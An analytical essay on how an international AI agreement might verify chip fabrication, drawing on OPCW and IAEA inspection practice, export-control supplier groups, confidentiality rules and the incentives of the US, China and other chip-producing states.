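| Who starts it | Another state | The IAEA | Usually the IAEA |
| Where | Any site | Declared locations; elsewhere, sampling comes first | Additional places, normally with the state's agreement |
| Warning before entry | Up to five days or more at an undeclared site | Usually 24 hours | Depends on consultations with the state |
| Record | No public request | Regular use | Very rare; North Korea refused one |

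### What chip inspectors would need to see

An AI agreement could simplify inspections by making it a violation to operate any undeclared fab. Inspectors would then only have to show that a suspected site contained listed chip-making machines. They would not have to work out which chips it had made, which would involve far more sensitive information.

At a declared fab, inspectors would check that machines were still there and that purchases roughly matched use. Suppose a fab has 200 etching machines on its declaration but has secretly moved 10 of them. If inspectors choose 40 serial numbers at random and ask to see those machines, they have about a 90% chance of choosing at least one that is missing:

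1 − (160/200 × 159/199 × … × 151/191) ≈ 0.90

Checking a sample of machines has only a 20% chance of revealing that a single one is missing, so inspectors should check every lithography machine. Inspectors should announce the serial numbers only after arriving at the fab, or the fab could bring those machines back before the inspection.

To track materials, inspectors would need delivery records, stock counts and the number of wafers the fab started and finished. The number of working chips per wafer is more sensitive, because it reveals a manufacturer's costs and how far a country's industry has advanced. Fabs could report it as a range, as chemical plants already do for Schedule 3 production.

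At a suspected fab, inspectors would look for cleanrooms, ultrapure water systems, process gas lines and chip-making machines. The Convention's five-day delay would matter less here than at a small laboratory, because the largest machines are hard to move. But a box of wafers or a few photomasks would fit in a car, and the Convention does not let inspectors search people or private cars leaving the site. Inspectors might therefore prove that a fab existed without learning how much it had produced.

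Managed access could protect many of the fab's secrets. Staff could switch off screens that show process recipes (the settings for temperature, gas flow and timing) and put away photomasks that carry customers' designs. If the fab covers a whole lithography machine, it should still have to let inspectors check the machine's serial number and connections.

Choosing the inspectors would be harder. The Convention bars nationals of the accusing and accused states from a challenge inspection team. The accusing state may send an observer, but the accused state can refuse to admit them. In a dispute between the United States and China, these rules would exclude many of the people who know how a modern fab works. Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese engineers could replace them, though some might later work for the fab's competitors.

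### Keeping the information secret

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call the underlying problem the "transparency-security tradeoff". The information a state reveals to prove its compliance may also make it less secure. For chips, that information could include the output of a fab that supplies the armed forces.

The OPCW and the IAEA both protect what they learn, but they share different amounts with governments. Under the Convention, states routinely receive one another's declarations, within limits, so they can judge compliance for themselves. The OPCW must treat information as confidential if the state that provided it asks, and staff see it only if their work requires it. Employees sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and they must not disclose secrets even after that. Some photographs and plans can stay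 locked at the inspected site.

This protection can be very strict. One of the eight countries that declared chemical weapons asked the OPCW to keep its name secret, and the OPCW refers to it only as "a State Party" in its report for 2024.

If an OPCW staff member leaks a secret, the Director-General can discipline them and, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution. But the OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, so a company could not claim compensation from it. Chip manufacturers would probably want an insurance fund to cover losses from leaks.

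The IAEA generally gives other governments its conclusions and keeps the underlying declarations confidential. Its Board approves the confidentiality rules and reviews them periodically. A state can use managed access to protect commercial secrets, but not to block the checks inspectors need to make sure nothing undeclared is there.

Chip manufacturers would probably prefer the IAEA's approach, but the United States and China might not trust an inspectorate's conclusions without seeing some of the evidence. One compromise would be to give governments the lists of sites and machines, while only the inspectorate saw purchase volumes and production data.

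### Are supplier groups cartels?

Many governments doubt that accepting inspections brings the trade benefits they were promised. Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits parties from keeping restrictions on one another that conflict with the treaty and impede peaceful trade in chemicals. Iran, Cuba, Pakistan and others have argued that the Australia Group's controls violate this article, because its members require export licences even for sales to countries that have joined the Convention and accepted its inspectors. Critics say the suppliers behave like a cartel that decides who may develop a chemical industry.

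In August 1992, as states were finishing the Convention, Australia announced on the group's behalf that members would review their export controls, with the aim of removing them for parties that fully complied with the treaty. More than 30 years later, the group still coordinates export controls.

Its members reply that the Convention also forbids them to help anyone acquire chemical weapons, and that they cannot be sure they are complying unless they check exports. They also say they refuse few sales and that licensing makes companies more confident about selling dual-use goods. This last argument is most convincing for goods that governments would otherwise not let companies sell, such as enrichment equipment, and weaker for ordinary industrial chemicals, which companies sold freely before the controls existed.

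The Japan Times' *Containing chemical weapons* (2006) praises the Chemical Weapons Convention for avoiding the "chemical apartheid" of a treaty with separate rules for states that possess chemical weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has such rules for nuclear weapons, letting five states keep theirs. An AI agreement that inspected Chinese fabs but not American ones would face a similar complaint.

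Some of the resentment comes from being outside the export control groups. India was a long-standing critic of export controls but joined the Australia Group in 2018. It applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016, but China has opposed its admission because India has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan, which is also outside the treaty, applied in the same month. The Suppliers Group decides by consensus, so a single objection can keep a country out, and ten years later neither has joined.

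The Nuclear Suppliers Group's consensus rule does not ensure that participants obey its guidelines. After China joined the group in 2004, it supplied more reactors to Pakistan, which does not accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities. China said an earlier agreement covered the sales. Other participants objected but could not stop the sales.

A chip suppliers' group would also have to choose whether to include China. If China joined and the group decided by consensus, China could block every new entry on the list. If China stayed outside, it would have good reason to call the group a cartel. Majority voting would allow faster updates, but a supplier that lost a vote might ignore the result.

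### Supply in exchange for inspection

Current American controls on advanced chip production in China rely on denial. A Chinese fab cannot obtain an EUV machine by letting inspectors in, so the controls give it no reason to admit them. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's Trigger List, by contrast, a state that accepts safeguards on all its nuclear activities becomes eligible to buy listed items.

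The United Arab Emirates benefited from a bargain of this kind. It brought an Additional Protocol into force, promised the United States that it would not enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, and bought four power reactors from South Korea, the last of which began commercial operation in 2024. Not every buyer would accept such terms, and the Emirates had no enrichment industry to give up.

| | Denial | Supply in exchange for inspection |
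|---|---|---|
| Who can buy | Countries and firms that the supplier trusts | Countries that declare all their fabs and admit inspectors |
| What suppliers learn after a refusal or sale | Mostly what intelligence agencies find | Machine locations, use and purchases |
| Effect on the buyer's industry | Slower growth and more reason to copy foreign machines | Faster growth and continued dependence on foreign parts |
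| Main danger | A supply chain that outsiders cannot see | The buyer withdraws after delivery |

Applied to chips, the most useful part of the nuclear bargain would be a requirement to declare every fab. A country that wanted foreign lithography machines would also have to let inspectors into fabs that used only domestic ones. Inspectors could then check production that left no foreign trade records.

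Withdrawal is a serious danger because the buyer would keep the machines. Similarly, Harack and colleagues think states could already verify an agreement to share AI chips, but only if the sender considered the risk of misuse tolerable. Suppliers of machines could reduce the risk by delivering spare parts gradually, so that a buyer who expelled inspectors would soon run short, at least until it learned to make its own.

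Buyers would also want protection from suppliers. After the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, its sanctions cut off much of Iran's expected trade while the IAEA still reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. A chip agreement could presume approval for sales to declared fabs, set deadlines for licensing decisions and require written reasons for a refusal. It could also maintain an international stock of spare parts, similar to the IAEA's reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan. States with safeguards can buy from that reserve if a political dispute interrupts their supply.

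The inspectorate would also need reliable funding. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid. The OPCW may have to pause the destruction of munitions in Syria. A chip inspectorate could charge a fee on equipment sales instead of relying on governments. A fee of about 0.25% on ASML's 2025 sales would have raised as much as the OPCW's annual budget.

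### Would the main countries agree?

China would gain the most from accepting inspections in exchange for supply, since its chipmakers still want foreign machines. It already admits international inspectors for some purposes. The OPCW carried out 13 inspections there in 2024 related to chemical weapons that Japan had abandoned. Inspecting fabs that may supply the Chinese military would be much more sensitive. China's interest in the bargain will also shrink as its own toolmakers improve.

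The United States would have to give up part of its current strategy, because selling China better machines would help the industry that American controls are meant to slow. It could offer less, such as parts and service for older machines but no EUV sales. China might then decide the offer was too small to justify opening all its fabs, and inspectors would learn less. The United States would also have to admit inspectors to its own fabs, which China might value more than some of the equipment.

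The Netherlands and Japan would have commercial reasons to support the bargain, because their companies could sell more to China under rules that no single government could suddenly change. But both would want a vote on those rules. South Korea would have to open the memory factories of Samsung and SK Hynix to inspectors.

Taiwan is a separate problem because most governments do not recognise it as a state, and it is not a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention. An AI agreement that left it out would miss TSMC's fabs there. The IAEA sets a precedent by inspecting Taiwan's nuclear facilities even though Taiwan is not a member. China and the United States would both have to accept a similar arrangement for the fabs.
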